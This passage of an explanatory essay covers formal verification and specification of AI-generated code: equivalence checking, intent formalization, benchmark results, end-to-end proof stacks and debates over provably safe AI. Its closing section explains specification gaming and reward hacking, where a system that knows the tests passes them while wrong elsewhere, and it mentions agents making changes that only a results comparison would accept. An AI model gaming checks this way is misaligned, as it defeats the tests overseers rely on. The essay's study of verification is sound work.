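Even with a perfect checker, someone would have to decide which differences matter. Hassnain compared return values, printed output, exit codes, error messages and the files that programs wrote, but didn't count a difference as a defect if it appeared only in the error messages. That suits most users, but not someone whose script searches those messages for a particular word. Hassnain also didn't count a different sequence of random numbers as a defect, because the C standard doesn't specify the sequence.

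Arithmetic with fractions raises the question in almost every GPU kernel. A 32-bit floating-point number holds only about seven digits, so 100,000,000 + 1 comes to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Fast kernels add numbers in a different order from the reference, so requiring identical bits would rule out many useful speedups. The proofs in *LARK* treat arithmetic as exact, which makes both orders equal but can miss errors. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) reports kernels that pass both tests and proofs about exact numbers but still go wrong in floating point. People have to choose how much error to tolerate. For some of the translators, Hassnain allowed a relative difference of one in a million.

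Most of these checks also ignore time and memory. In Heumann's game, the agents replaced simple reads of the configuration settings with table lookups that took orders of magnitude longer. That change would pass a comparison of results alone, and so would a program that leaks a secret through its timing, as Spectre made processors do.

So people still have to write a specification, but a much shorter one. They need to state which inputs to allow, which effects to compare, how much difference to tolerate and what should improve.

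### Which tasks have something to match

TechSpot expects the approach to work wherever old and new outputs can be compared, including the batch programs that banks run. Many other tasks have only a partial reference. After a bug fix, a program should match its old version on every input that the bug didn't affect, but the old version can't show what should happen on the rest. For a marketing campaign, even last year's successful campaign can't serve as a reference, because customers have already seen it and the company wants new customers.

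| Task for an agent | Is there a reference? | What equivalence would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Refactor a program (tidy the code without changing what it does) | Yes, the program as it was | The same results, files and errors for every permitted input |
| Speed up a GPU kernel | Yes, the slower version | The same numbers, within an agreed error |
| Translate C into Rust | Yes, wherever the C has defined behaviour | The Rust does only what the C could have done |
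| Rebuild a game's source code | Yes, the game that shipped | The same bytes from the same compiler |
| Replace a bank's batch program | Yes, including past inputs and outputs | The same balances from the same transactions, old mistakes included |
| Write a C compiler | Partly: other compilers, where they agree | Compiled programs behave the same, though their machine code differs |
| Fix a bug | Partly: the old program, on inputs the bug doesn't affect | No change on those inputs; someone must say what is right on the others |
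| Add a feature | Partly: the existing features | The existing features still work as before; the new one has nothing to match |
| Translate a contract into French | Yes, but its meaning isn't formal | The same rights and duties, which a lawyer has to judge |
| Design a new kind of chip block | Only if someone writes a reference model | The same outputs as the model, including its misreadings of the request |
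| Plan a business trip | No, only earlier trips as examples | Nothing useful, since the dates, prices and purpose have changed |
| Run a marketing campaign | No | Nothing; the company wants a result it doesn't have yet |

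## When there is nothing to match, can intent be written as a checkable specification?

A customer who wants a feature that no program has yet can't point to an old version for the new code to match. Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in March 2026 that AI models should in such cases help people write the specification as well as the code. In this approach, which Lahiri calls "intent formalization", a model turns an informal request into statements that a machine can check, and a tool checks the code against them.

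Models produce code faster than anyone can review it, and the code usually looks right even when it isn't. Tools for testing and proving programs have matured over decades, but they need a specification to check against. Lahiri therefore expects better specifications to improve reliability more than better code generation would.

How much to specify depends on how reliable the program has to be. A few tests take the least work and can settle the most likely misunderstandings. A full functional specification takes more work because it defines the right result for every input, which lets a proof tool check the code. In some fields, people can write the specification in a domain-specific language, a notation for one kind of task, and a tool can generate the code from it.

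### Removing duplicates from a list

Lahiri's example is a request to remove the duplicates from a list of numbers. Given [3, 1, 3, 2], most programmers would keep one copy of each number. But someone looking for customers who ordered only once would want to remove every repeated number, which leaves [1, 2]. If one copy is kept, the request doesn't specify the order either. Keeping the first 3 gives [3, 1, 2], keeping the last gives [1, 3, 2], and some programs sort the list.

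One test answers both questions:

```
assert remove_duplicates([3, 1, 3, 2]) == [3, 1, 2]
```

But it covers only one input. A program that deletes just the first extra copy it finds will pass, even though it turns [5, 5, 5] into [5, 5].

A postcondition is a statement that must be true of a function's result, whatever the input. Here is a first attempt in Python:

```
assert all(x in numbers for x in result)             # 1: nothing new
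assert len(set(result)) == len(result)               # 2: no repeats
```

Every correct result satisfies these two lines. So does an empty list, which contains nothing new and no repeats. A program that throws away its input and always returns an empty list would pass. Two more lines fix this and also settle the order:

```
assert all(x in result for x in numbers)             # 3: nothing lost
assert result == sorted(result, key=numbers.index)   # 4: original order
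```

Line 4 sorts the result by where each number first appears in the input, and requires that the sorting changes nothing.

| Output for [3, 1, 3, 2] | Lines 1–2 | Lines 1–3 | Lines 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| [1, 2, 3] | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| [1, 2] | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| [] | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Number of outputs accepted | 16 | 6 | 1 |

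Mistakes like this are easy to make. Lahiri gives a postcondition for the other reading, in which every copy of a repeated number is removed. It requires each number in the result to occur exactly once in the input, and each number that occurs exactly once in the input to be in the result. But it doesn't forbid repeats in the result, so for the input [3, 1, 3, 2] it accepts [1, 1, 2] as well as [1, 2].

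Python checks these assertions only when the program runs. To prove them for every input, a programmer can write them in a language such as Dafny, which comes with a proof tool, or use Verus, a proof tool for Rust.

In SQL, the language for querying databases, the whole request is `SELECT DISTINCT`. The language's designers have already decided that the query keeps one copy of each duplicated row and that the rows can come in any order unless the user specifies one. Lahiri's example of a domain-specific language is 3D, which describes the layout of binary data. In a system called 3DGen, AI models read the documents that define internet protocols and write descriptions in 3D, and a compiler turns these into C code with a proof that the code follows the description. The system has produced parsers, programs that read incoming data, for 20 standard formats. The proof doesn't cover the step from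 English to 3D, which the system checks with generated tests.

Even an incomplete postcondition can catch bugs. Lahiri reports an experiment on Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. Postconditions that models had written from English descriptions caught one bug in eight, including some that Daikon missed. Daikon is an older tool that infers postconditions from a program's runs, so it can only describe what the program already does.

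### Asking the user about examples

Users don't want to answer many questions, so a tool has to choose its questions well. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called TiCoder, in which a model writes several programs for the user's request, along with several tests. TiCoder runs every program on every test, asks the user about the test that splits the programs most evenly, and discards the programs that contradict the answer. For example, if half of the programs keep one copy of a repeated number in a list and half drop every copy, a test on [3, 1, 3, 2] separates them, while a test on [1, 2, 3] doesn't because no number repeats.

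The team, which included Lahiri, tried this with 15 Python programmers, who each did three tasks. Every task came with five programs, one correct and four faulty ones that GPT-3.5 had written, and the participants had to find the correct one or say that there was none. With only the list of programs, they answered correctly 40 percent of the time. When they first judged two tests as right or wrong, they answered correctly 84 percent of the time and found the work less demanding. Lahiri later described the participants as professional developers, but most came from academia.

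In a third version, users supplied the expected output, and they were right 64 percent of the time. With so few people, that wasn't a statistically significant improvement on 40 percent. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0, and everyone who saw that answer accepted it. Half of those who had to write the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues suspect that some users would also have approved a 3 if the tool had proposed it. After a wrong reply, TiCoder throws away every correct program.

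They also ran a larger test with a simulated user that looked up each answer in a reference solution and so never made a mistake. Within five questions, the share of correct programs rose by about 46 percentage points on average, though real users would presumably gain less.

### Testing a specification

A tester can check a specification before anyone writes the program by giving it inputs paired with outputs. It should accept the right outputs and reject the wrong ones. Wrong outputs are easy to make by mutation, which means slightly changing a right one. In the duplicates example, a specification missing line 3 would accept [3, 1, 2] with a number dropped, and one missing line 4 would accept it with two numbers swapped. Some mutated outputs may still be right, because a user may not care about the order. Lahiri therefore measures the share of mutated outputs that a specification rejects,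 and doesn't require it to reject them all.

Researchers call these two properties soundness and completeness, but they disagree on which is which. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it accepts everything correct, while Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, call it sound if it rejects everything incorrect.

Mutation can catch errors that experts overlook. In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024), Lahiri tested Dafny specifications that GPT-4 had written and experts had already rated. The experts had rated one specification, for finding the elements two lists have in common, as "strong", but it accepted an empty list as the answer whatever the two lists contained.

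*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experience on a larger scale, with 1,006 programming problems whose specifications human experts had reviewed. Testing with mutated outputs then exposed 60 postconditions that were too loose. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number isn't there. Its postcondition also accepted −9 and −8.

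Agarwal and colleagues took more natural mistakes from Codeforces, a programming contest site where competitors can "hack" each other's solutions by finding inputs that break them. The wrong outputs of those solutions make good tests because real programmers' mistakes produced them. Without tests that a specification should reject, GPT-5.3-Codex appeared to write a correct specification for 77 percent of the problems. With them, the figure fell to 58 percent. When the same model judged 191 of its own faulty specifications, it approved 49.

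All these tests require some known correct outputs. The researchers took theirs from problems that already had solutions. For a new request, only the user can provide them, and Lahiri admits there is no other authority on whether a specification is correct.

### How well models write and prove specifications

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) set an early baseline with 189 small tasks in Lean. The best general-purpose model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6 percent of them and a correct specification for 52.3 percent, but completed a proof for only 4.9 percent. The most recent proving score comes from *AutoSpec* (November 2026), in which Claude Opus 5.5 solved 73.0 percent of 159 tasks, though fewer than half of the harder ones.

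| Benchmark | Best model | Correct specification | Successful proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, 2025 | o3 | 52.3% | 4.9% |
| Xie and colleagues, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57.2% | 13.8% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | Not tested |
| *AutoSpec*, November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 73.0% |

The tasks and conditions differ. o3 had one attempt at each proof, while Opus 5.5 could work for up to 100 turns, inspect unfinished proofs and recover from errors. The language matters too. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models finished specifications and asked for code with a proof. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny but only 27 percent in Lean.

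Models can often write a program without being able to specify it. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex had written correct Python for 153 of 187 problems that it had specified incorrectly. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5 percent of Xie and colleagues' problems, but got the specification, code and proof all right for only 6.8 percent.

The scores for specifications also depend heavily on how thorough the tests are. *VeriScale* (2026) describes a tougher set of tests for VERINA, which lowered GPT-5.5's score for code by 11 percent and its score for specifications by 24 percent. The human-written answers contain errors too. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports that VERINA's own specifications were wrong for 8.5 percent of its problems, while an AI system's were wrong for 2.6 percent. In *WybeCoder* (2026), AI models proved that 12 of the specifications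 they were given could not be satisfied by any program.

### What a correct specification is worth

Contest problems are small and carefully worded. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 500 real issues, mostly bug reports, from Python projects. In one, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram because it had calculated the plot's bounds from a simplified set of points. The formal specification requires a box that contains every point and has a point touching each side. Without the second condition, a box that is far too large would also pass.

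The team had AI models write these specifications, but let them see the correct fix and the hidden tests. It kept a specification only if the fixed code satisfied it and the buggy code didn't. The team also tried small mutations of the fixed code. It then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the issues with different kinds of help.

| What the agent worked with | Issues whose hidden tests it passed |
|---|---|
| The issue alone | 85.0% |
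| A proof tool, and instructions to write its own specification | 84.8% |
| The names of the functions and files to change | 88.2% |
| A proof tool and the correct specification | 95.1% |

The correct specification helped the agent a lot, and only partly because it revealed which functions to change. Writing its own specification didn't help at all. AI auditors approved only 56 percent of the specifications the agent wrote. Most of the rejected ones left out functions that the fix also had to change, though they were usually right about the functions they described. An agent that has overlooked part of the problem will leave that part out of its specification too, and the proof will still succeed.

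The experiment also shows how much the hidden tests miss. Without help, the agent passed them on 85.0 percent of the issues. Auditors then searched for inputs on which the passing fixes behaved differently from the correct ones. They found such inputs for nearly a third of those fixes, which makes them suspect and lowers the agent's success rate to 58.2 percent.

The correct specifications came from the correct fixes, so this agent effectively had something to match. The ten-point gain shows how much a good specification would help if someone could write it before the solution existed.

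### Formal text that looks like English

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal language for people who can't program. Its system, Astrogator, checks programs written in Ansible, a language for configuring computers remotely. A specification reads like terse English, for example `install zsh; set default shell for user="dev" to zsh`. It leaves out technical details the user may not know. A user can write "numpy", the name of a Python library, and Astrogator looks up the package's name on each operating system.

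Six models each wrote ten programs for each of 21 tasks. Only 334 of the 1,260 programs were correct, though most of the models were small even for 2025. Astrogator accepted 83 percent of the correct programs and rejected 92 percent of the wrong ones. About 80 percent of the programs it accepted were correct, compared with 27 percent of the full set.

Despite the paper's title, the researchers wrote all 21 formal specifications by hand. They expect that language models can do this translation, but they tested neither that nor whether users can tell when a specification is wrong.

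Astrogator wrongly accepted 70 programs, and 49 of them were for a single task, copying a file from one place to another on the remote computer. These programs instead took the file from the computer running Ansible. Astrogator accepted them because they would work if that computer had a file with the same contents. It listed this assumption in its output, where a user could have objected. TiCoder might never have raised the issue, because it only queries the user when programs disagree, and in a similar example all six models interpreted "copy a file" as copying from the computer running Ansible.

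### The case against ordinary language

Long before language models existed, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra attacked the idea of instructing computers in English or Dutch. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, he argued that having the machine do more of the work doesn't necessarily leave less for people, because communicating with it becomes harder. Formal notation has only a few simple rules, which exclude a great deal of nonsense. Dijkstra pointed out that symbols let schoolchildren do mathematics that once took a genius. He thought that people call their own language natural because it lets them easily make "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious".

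The customer's sentence about the 4-bit adder is a statement of that kind. No circuit can satisfy it when A and B are both 15, even though it sounds reasonable.

Dijkstra also suspected that machines programmed in ordinary language would be as difficult to make as to use. AI agents now follow instructions in English, so he was too pessimistic about making them. He was closer to right about the difficulty of using them. Lahiri largely agrees, since in Lahiri's proposal English is only the starting point and the tools check the formal text. *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* goes further and proposes to "ditch natural language entirely" for large programs that AI periodically regenerates.

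Ma and colleagues' experiment offers some support for this. When they gave the agent the correct specification in structured English, it passed the hidden tests on 97.8 percent of the issues, slightly more than with the formal versions, but only 80.0 percent survived the search for differences from the correct fix. With the formal versions, hardly any fixes failed the final check, but that check was a proof against the specification rather than the same search, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

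### When the specification is as long as the program

Programmers have long joked that a specification detailed enough to generate a program is code. Gabriella Gonzalez argues this seriously in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026). OpenAI had published a specification for Symphony, a program that manages coding agents, and invited people to have an agent build it in any language. Gonzalez found that the specification contained formulas, lists of database fields and passages of near-code. When she asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell, the result had several bugs, and even after she had them fixed, it made no progress on a simple request.

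*A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* replies that a specification describes a set of acceptable programs, while code is one member of that set. Someone who asks for a tool to convert miles to kilometres may not care whether it multiplies by 1.61 or 1.609. If they would be happy with any reasonable program that fits the request, the request was detailed enough.

Specifications can also be much shorter than programs. Even Symphony's was only a sixth as long as the program OpenAI supplied with it. A specification for sorting only has to require that the output be in order and contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. This applies equally to a ten-line program and a fast library routine of several hundred lines. Someone still has to define "in order", though. Wayne notes in *why dont people use formal methods* that "sorted" doesn't specify what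 to sort or by which criteria.

In *All You Need is Specs?*, Breunig (2026) released a library with no code, only a specification and tests from which an AI model can write the code. The library turns times into phrases such as "3 hours ago". According to *Coding is over. But the specs still need to be written*, the specification and tests are 500 lines each, and Claude implemented the library in 250 lines of Python.

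The difference probably depends on whether the hard part is producing the result or deciding what it should be. A sorted list is easy to recognise and harder to produce efficiently, so its specification can leave out the method. Phrases like "3 hours ago" are easy to produce, but someone has to decide when minutes become hours and when to round up, and no general rule settles those choices. Much business software is like this. Removing duplicates is too, since it takes one short line of Python but four lines of postcondition.

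A specification longer than the program can still serve as a second description to check the program against, but it won't save the writer any work.

### Approving what one can't read

If a model writes the specification, a person has to approve it, and may click "yes" on a page of logical symbols without checking it. The experts who approved specifications that allowed an empty list, or −9 as a position, could read the notation and still missed the gap, so someone who can't read it is even less likely to notice one.

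Formal text that resembles English is easier to read, but it can also mislead. One of Astrogator's tasks was to create a file with certain contents if it didn't already exist. Most people would take this to mean that an existing file should stay as it is. Astrogator's formal language doesn't imply that, because programs may do more than the specification requires. Astrogator therefore accepted four programs that overwrote the file every time.

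A better way to check whether people understand a specification is to see if they can predict what it allows. A tool could show them several outcomes, ask which ones the specification allows, and compare their answers with the checker's. It should include strange outcomes that the specification does allow. For example, if a specification for removing duplicates from a list requires only that the output contain no duplicates, it allows an empty list. People who can't read a postcondition can still see that an empty list isn't what they asked for.

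## Does proving a whole stack reduce what people must specify?

A proof that a program removes duplicates from a list relies on the definition of the programming language as well as the program's own four-line postcondition. The compiler must follow that language definition and the definition of the processor's instructions, and the processor's designers rely on the definition of their hardware language. A language definition can fill a book, and a mistake in any of these definitions can make the finished system go wrong.

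Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, argues in *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* (2026) that people don't have to trust most of this text. If engineers prove the program, the compiler and the processor together, which is called end-to-end verification, people only need to check the specifications at the top and bottom of the stack. A larger proof can therefore leave people with less to check than a smaller one.

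### How a specification drops out of the proof

Even when source code has been proved correct, a bug in the compiler or processor can make the program misbehave, so Chlipala wants the proof to cover both. But each added layer needs a specification that connects it to its neighbour, which seems to create new places for mistakes.

His answer is to use the same formal text on both sides of each connection. Let T be the requirement at the top, M the definition of the programming language, and B the description of the hardware at the bottom. Engineers prove two statements:

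- If the hardware behaves as B describes, compiled programs behave as M requires.
- If programs behave as M requires, this program meets T.

So if the hardware behaves as B describes, this program meets T. M doesn't appear in that conclusion because it was only an intermediate step.

If M specifies behavior the compiler doesn't deliver, the first proof fails. If M guarantees too little for the program to rely on, the second proof fails. If both proofs succeed despite a mistake in M, the mistake doesn't affect T. Someone still has to write M, but mistakes in it waste the team's time instead of giving them a false guarantee. In CompCert, by contrast, the definition of C stays in the trusted base.

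The two proofs fit together only if one proof system can handle both. *The Role of Automated Reasoning in Integrated System Verification Environments* (Good, Kaufmann and Moore, 1992) explains why many tools of the time couldn't do this. Those tools turned a program and its specification into formulas to prove, but the meaning of the programming language was implicit in the tool's own code. So an engineer could use them to check programs in the language, but not to prove that a compiler implemented it.

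### A mismatch that separate proofs miss

Chlipala's example is a program that reads the 101st element of a list of 100. The programmer's proof assumes that this read returns a safe default value, say 0. The compiler's proof treats it as undefined behaviour, so the compiler may remove safety checks later in the program.

| What the proofs assume about the read | Program's proof | Compiler's proof |
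|---|---|---|
| The program's proof assumes 0; the compiler's assumes "undefined" | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Both assume 0 | Succeeds | Fails |
| Both assume "undefined" | Fails | Succeeds |

In the first row, both teams have a valid proof and the finished system can still misbehave. A joint proof rules out that row because it uses only one definition of the language. If reading past the end is defined to return 0, the compiler's proof fails because the compiler doesn't produce code that returns 0. If it is undefined, the program's proof fails because the program does read past the end. Either failure alerts the engineers, who can then change the program or the compiler.

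Adding a layer at the top can help in the same way. Suppose the 4-bit adder sets the brightness of a pixel, and the top requirement is that adding light never makes a pixel darker. The adder's overflow behaviour is then an internal detail, and nobody has to think about it to write the requirement. The proof fails if the adder wraps around, because 5 + 12 then gives 1, which is darker than either input. But a circuit that always outputs 15 would meet the requirement, so people still have to write the top requirement carefully.

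An incomplete requirement can still be useful. *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (Chlipala, 2018) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path through a network. Engineers could prove that it returns a shortest path, or any path, or merely a list of points that exist in the network. If an attacker can take over the program by writing past the end of its memory, all three proofs fail, because the attacker could make it return anything. Proving even the weakest requirement therefore rules out that attack, although the requirement doesn't mention it.

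However, a joint proof doesn't help with effects that the top requirement leaves out. If neither the requirement nor the layers below mention time, the proof can succeed even on a processor that leaks secrets through timing, as in Spectre. Chlipala recommends that definitions of programs record when each visible action happens.

### The stack from the 1980s

US Defense Department criteria called for verified code in systems above their A1 security rating. Bevier, Hunt and Young objected in *Toward Verified Execution Environments* (1987) that this requirement still left a considerable gap between the specified system and compiled code running on hardware. Between 1985 and 1988, they and their colleagues at Computational Logic Inc. in Texas closed much of that gap.

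Their stack had a processor described in logic gates, an assembly language called Piton, and a compiler for Micro-Gypsy, a small language related to Pascal. They proved, roughly, that an error-free Micro-Gypsy program, once translated and run on the processor, gives the answer that Micro-Gypsy's definition requires. The top specification was therefore the definition of a whole language, so anyone who wanted a correct program still had to specify what it should do and prove that it did.

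*Special Issue on System Verification* (Bevier, Hunt and colleagues, 1989) presented the stack, which also included a small operating system kernel. But no factory could make its processor, the FM8502, partly because it had unrealistic fan-out, meaning a single wire had to drive too many gates.

*The Verification of a Bit-slice ALU* (Hunt and Brock, 1989) gives a small example of what a proof can leave out. A selector outputs one of two numbers, depending on a control wire. In a simple 32-bit version, one wire drives 64 gate inputs. In a second version, no wire drives more than six, but signals pass through up to ten gates instead of three. Hunt and Brock proved that both versions always select the same number. A proof about zeros and ones treats the two as equivalent, even though a factory might be able to build only one of them.

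The company then wrote a more detailed hardware language, in which engineers could also analyse fan-out and delay, and used it to design a new processor, the FM9001. The chip maker LSI Logic manufactured the processor, which had about 28,000 transistors. Moving the rest of the stack to the new chip took less than one person-week, because the assembler's upper specification hadn't changed and the proofs above it still held. According to Good and colleagues, the whole FM9001 stack contained about 2,500 definitions and 5,500 lemmas, which are smaller theorems used in a larger proof.

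Matt Wilding later wrote, and proved correct, a Piton program that plays Nim. Nobody had tested the processor, the Piton compiler or the program in the usual way. All three worked the first time, and Wilding wrote that "we would have been surprised if any had not".

### A light bulb, a garage door and an operating system

Chlipala's group at MIT later built a similar stack for RISC-V. The group's first complete system switches a light bulb on and off in response to commands from a network. They first built it with an ordinary microcontroller and C code compiled with GCC (Chlipala, Erbsen and colleagues, 2020, *The Verified IoT Lightbulb*). They then replaced the hardware and the software with verified versions, and showed that each verified part worked with the conventional version of the other.

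*Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) presents a single Coq proof that covers the application, device drivers, compiler and a processor that ran on an FPGA. Because the proof includes the processor, people need to trust only the definition of the hardware language, not the definition of RISC-V instructions.

The group's garage-door opener does more but covers fewer layers. It opens the door only for the owner of a secret cryptographic key. *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2024) proves all of its software correct but not its processor. The top theorem refers to machine code, network packets and the mathematics of the cryptography. The proofs of different parts use very different methods, and Erbsen and colleagues write that a reader can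 check the theorem without understanding any of them. Erbsen's doctoral thesis, *Foundational Integration Verification of Diverse Software and Hardware Components*, describes this line of work as a "several-year, several-person" effort.

AI agents have since made much larger proofs practical. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like operating system not designed for verification. It runs on several processor cores at once and has to recover its files after a power failure. Part of the top theorem is that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can only output `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. To meet it, the kernel has to handle memory, interrupts and the disk correctly, though none of these appear in the theorem. The compiler doesn't have to be trusted, because the theorem is about the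 bytes it produced.

| System | What people must check at the top | What they must trust at the bottom | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational Logic's first stack | The definition of Micro-Gypsy | A description of the processor's gates | 1985 to 1988 |
| Light bulb | How the bulb responds to network commands | The definition of a hardware language | Several people over several years, including the garage door |
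| Garage door | How the door responds to network packets, and the mathematics of the cryptography | The definition of RISC-V machine code | See above |
| xv6 | What may appear on the console | Models of RISC-V cores, memory and devices | 102 days, with AI agents |

In every case people must also trust the proof checker.

The xv6 proof is about 1.6 million lines, for a kernel of 6,657 lines. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the 2009 proof of seL4, another operating system kernel, at 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. The kernels differ, and the 102 days for xv6 are elapsed time rather than hours worked, but the saving in labor must be large. Nobody has to read the xv6 proof, because Rocq checks it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich still designed much of the structure between the top and bottom of the stack, and their instructions to the agents were about three times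 as long as their paper.

They found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the RISC-V model they used, which comes from the organisation that maintains the standard. So a proof can expose mistakes in the hardware model too. But it is more likely to expose a mistake that makes the proof harder than one that gives the hardware guarantees it doesn't have, since that would only make the proof easier.

A system that never printed anything would also satisfy the top theorem, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 and see that it responds. They also haven't proved that one process can't read another's data.

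### From processors to the world

Chlipala suggests that these lessons may also apply to AI systems that rewrite their own code. People would check the specification of such a system's external behavior and let its internals change, as long as each change came with a proof.

For an AI agent that acts in the world, the statement at the bottom has to describe more than a processor. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The specification is T in the earlier argument, and the world model is B.

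Two of the paper's co-authors, Tegmark and Omohundro, had already made the stronger claim in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that proofs of this kind would soon be technically feasible and were the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks).

ARIA, a British government research agency, funds work on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme. A notebook for the programme from the research lab Ink & Switch begins with the world model. It develops a notation in which tokens carrying data move between the parts of a diagram, partly at random, and applies it to a gas supply chain, a fleet of trucks and a chip factory. These systems are complicated, but their parts are much easier to list than everything a general-purpose agent might affect.

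The main objection, which the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith made in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), is that a proof relates a program to a model of the world, but no proof relates the model to the world itself. Smith recalled that in 1960 an American early-warning system reported a large Soviet missile attack because its radar in Greenland had picked up the rising moon. A program could have been correct according to a model that left out the moon.

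The philosopher James Fetzer took this further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that mathematicians can prove things about abstract programs, but that a program running on a computer is a physical process, and only experience can show how such a process behaves.

In 2024 Andrew Dickson applied similar doubts to AI safety. He argued that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules like those of a programming language, and that even if they did, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions. For instance, proving that a new molecule is harmless would require a far more exact model of the human body than anyone has.

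Omohundro replied that critics were reading the claim backwards. He meant that if a system guarantees a safety property, there is a proof of it, and making that proof explicit has many benefits when it is practical. He wasn't promising that formal methods could guarantee any safety property someone might want. This more modest position leaves open how many important properties of AI systems anyone could prove.

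Chlipala accepts much of the objection. In *Abstraction Boundaries and Bubbles of Legibility* he writes that true certainty about a system's behaviour is impossible, since the light bulb's switch might start a fire, or someone could flip bits in the processor with a hair dryer. He thinks proofs about computers are still worthwhile because engineers have worked hard to make silicon behave like the model. Voltages vary continuously, but chips push them towards two extremes, which designers can treat as 0 and 1. Stray particles from space can still flip a bit, but this is rare enough that designers can usually ignore it.

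An attacker can make such failures more common. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory cells repeatedly until bits in neighbouring cells flip, and Omohundro notes that attackers have used this to extract cryptographic keys. He proposes using AI and formal methods to design chips that provably prevent the attack, which would extend the proof further into the physics of the hardware.

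Chlipala would also change the physical environment to fit the model. He imagines a fully automated factory with no people inside, where machines follow fixed paths past easily detected markers. People would specify what the factory delivers, but not how it does the work. They would also have to rule out toxic fumes leaking through the walls, which requires a good model of the physics. This plan would help less with an agent whose job is to deal with people.

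### When there are no layers to prove

The end-to-end argument also assumes that the system has layers, with a statement like M between each pair. Alex Flint questions this for AI in *Search versus design*. When people design something, they divide it into parts that each have a simple and accurate description. Machine learning instead searches through a huge number of possible networks for one that scores well, and nothing in the search favours parts that people can describe. (Engineers call the stages of a neural network layers, but nobody has specified what each stage should pass to the next.)

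Flint's example is a neural network trained to sort whole numbers. This is an easy case, because everyone agrees on what "sorted" means and the examples are unlimited. Even if the network passed every test, Flint wouldn't trust it where lives depended on it, because some lists will always be longer than any in the tests. He would first want to take it apart and work out what each piece did.

Without an intermediate statement, a verifier has to get from B to T in one step. Equivalence checkers face a similar difficulty when two multipliers share no internal wires. Many networks also have no T to prove. For example, people train a network to distinguish cats from dogs because nobody knows how to write down the difference.

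Flint proposed automating design so that design could compete with search. AI agents that write programs have partly achieved this. Machine learning produced the models behind these agents, but the code the agents write usually has functions and modules that people can describe and tools can check one at a time.

This suggests verifying what an AI produces instead of the AI itself. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes using powerful networks to write code with a proof, and running that code instead of the network. His team is trying this on the messaging app Signal. The network can be opaque because a small program checks the proof. Chlipala proposes that companies keep and audit formal specifications, and have AI regenerate the code whenever they need a new version. In *formal verification the ultimate fitness function*, he also suggests using proof to guide a search, so that candidates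 do well only if a tool can verify them.

An example from 2026 shows what people still have to check. Lean (2026), the project behind the proof assistant of that name, reports that a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean. The AI's version passed the library's tests, and the AI proved this about it:

*For all data and every compression level, compressing the data and then decompressing the result gives back the original data, provided that it fits within the size limit.*

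The theorem is short, and it covers every possible file. But a compressor that returned its input unchanged, paired with a decompressor that did the same, would also satisfy it. The theorem doesn't require the output to be smaller than the input or to be in a format that other programs can read. Users have to rely on the tests or on further theorems for those properties.

Running the code instead of the network works only if a program can do the job. Someone who wants a conversation, or a description of a photograph, needs the network itself. Engineers can still prove properties of the system around it. In xv6, a user can run an unverified program in a sandbox, and the proof guarantees that the program can't damage the kernel or change any files except those it was given access to. But the program can print anything on the console until the next restart. An AI model in such a sandbox couldn't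 delete the user's files, but it could still give the user a wrong answer.

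## What changes when the system being checked can exploit the check?

The faulty synthesis tool that dropped a term from the carry formula would have dropped it whatever tests the engineers had planned. Chip designers and compiler writers have always relied on their tools' errors being independent of the checks. Their tools can be badly wrong, but a synthesis tool contains no model of the equivalence checker and doesn't shape its output to get past one.

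That is why a fairly small number of random tests can be good evidence. The faulty formula is wrong in one row out of eight, so the chance that 100 random tests all miss it is less than two in a million. But suppose the designer of a 4-bit adder has seen the 100 input pairs that the customer will try, and only wants to pass. The designer can build a circuit that is right for those 100 pairs and wrong for the other 156. It will pass every time, but passing will be no evidence about the untested pairs. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking, which means meeting the letter of a goal or test while defeating its purpose.

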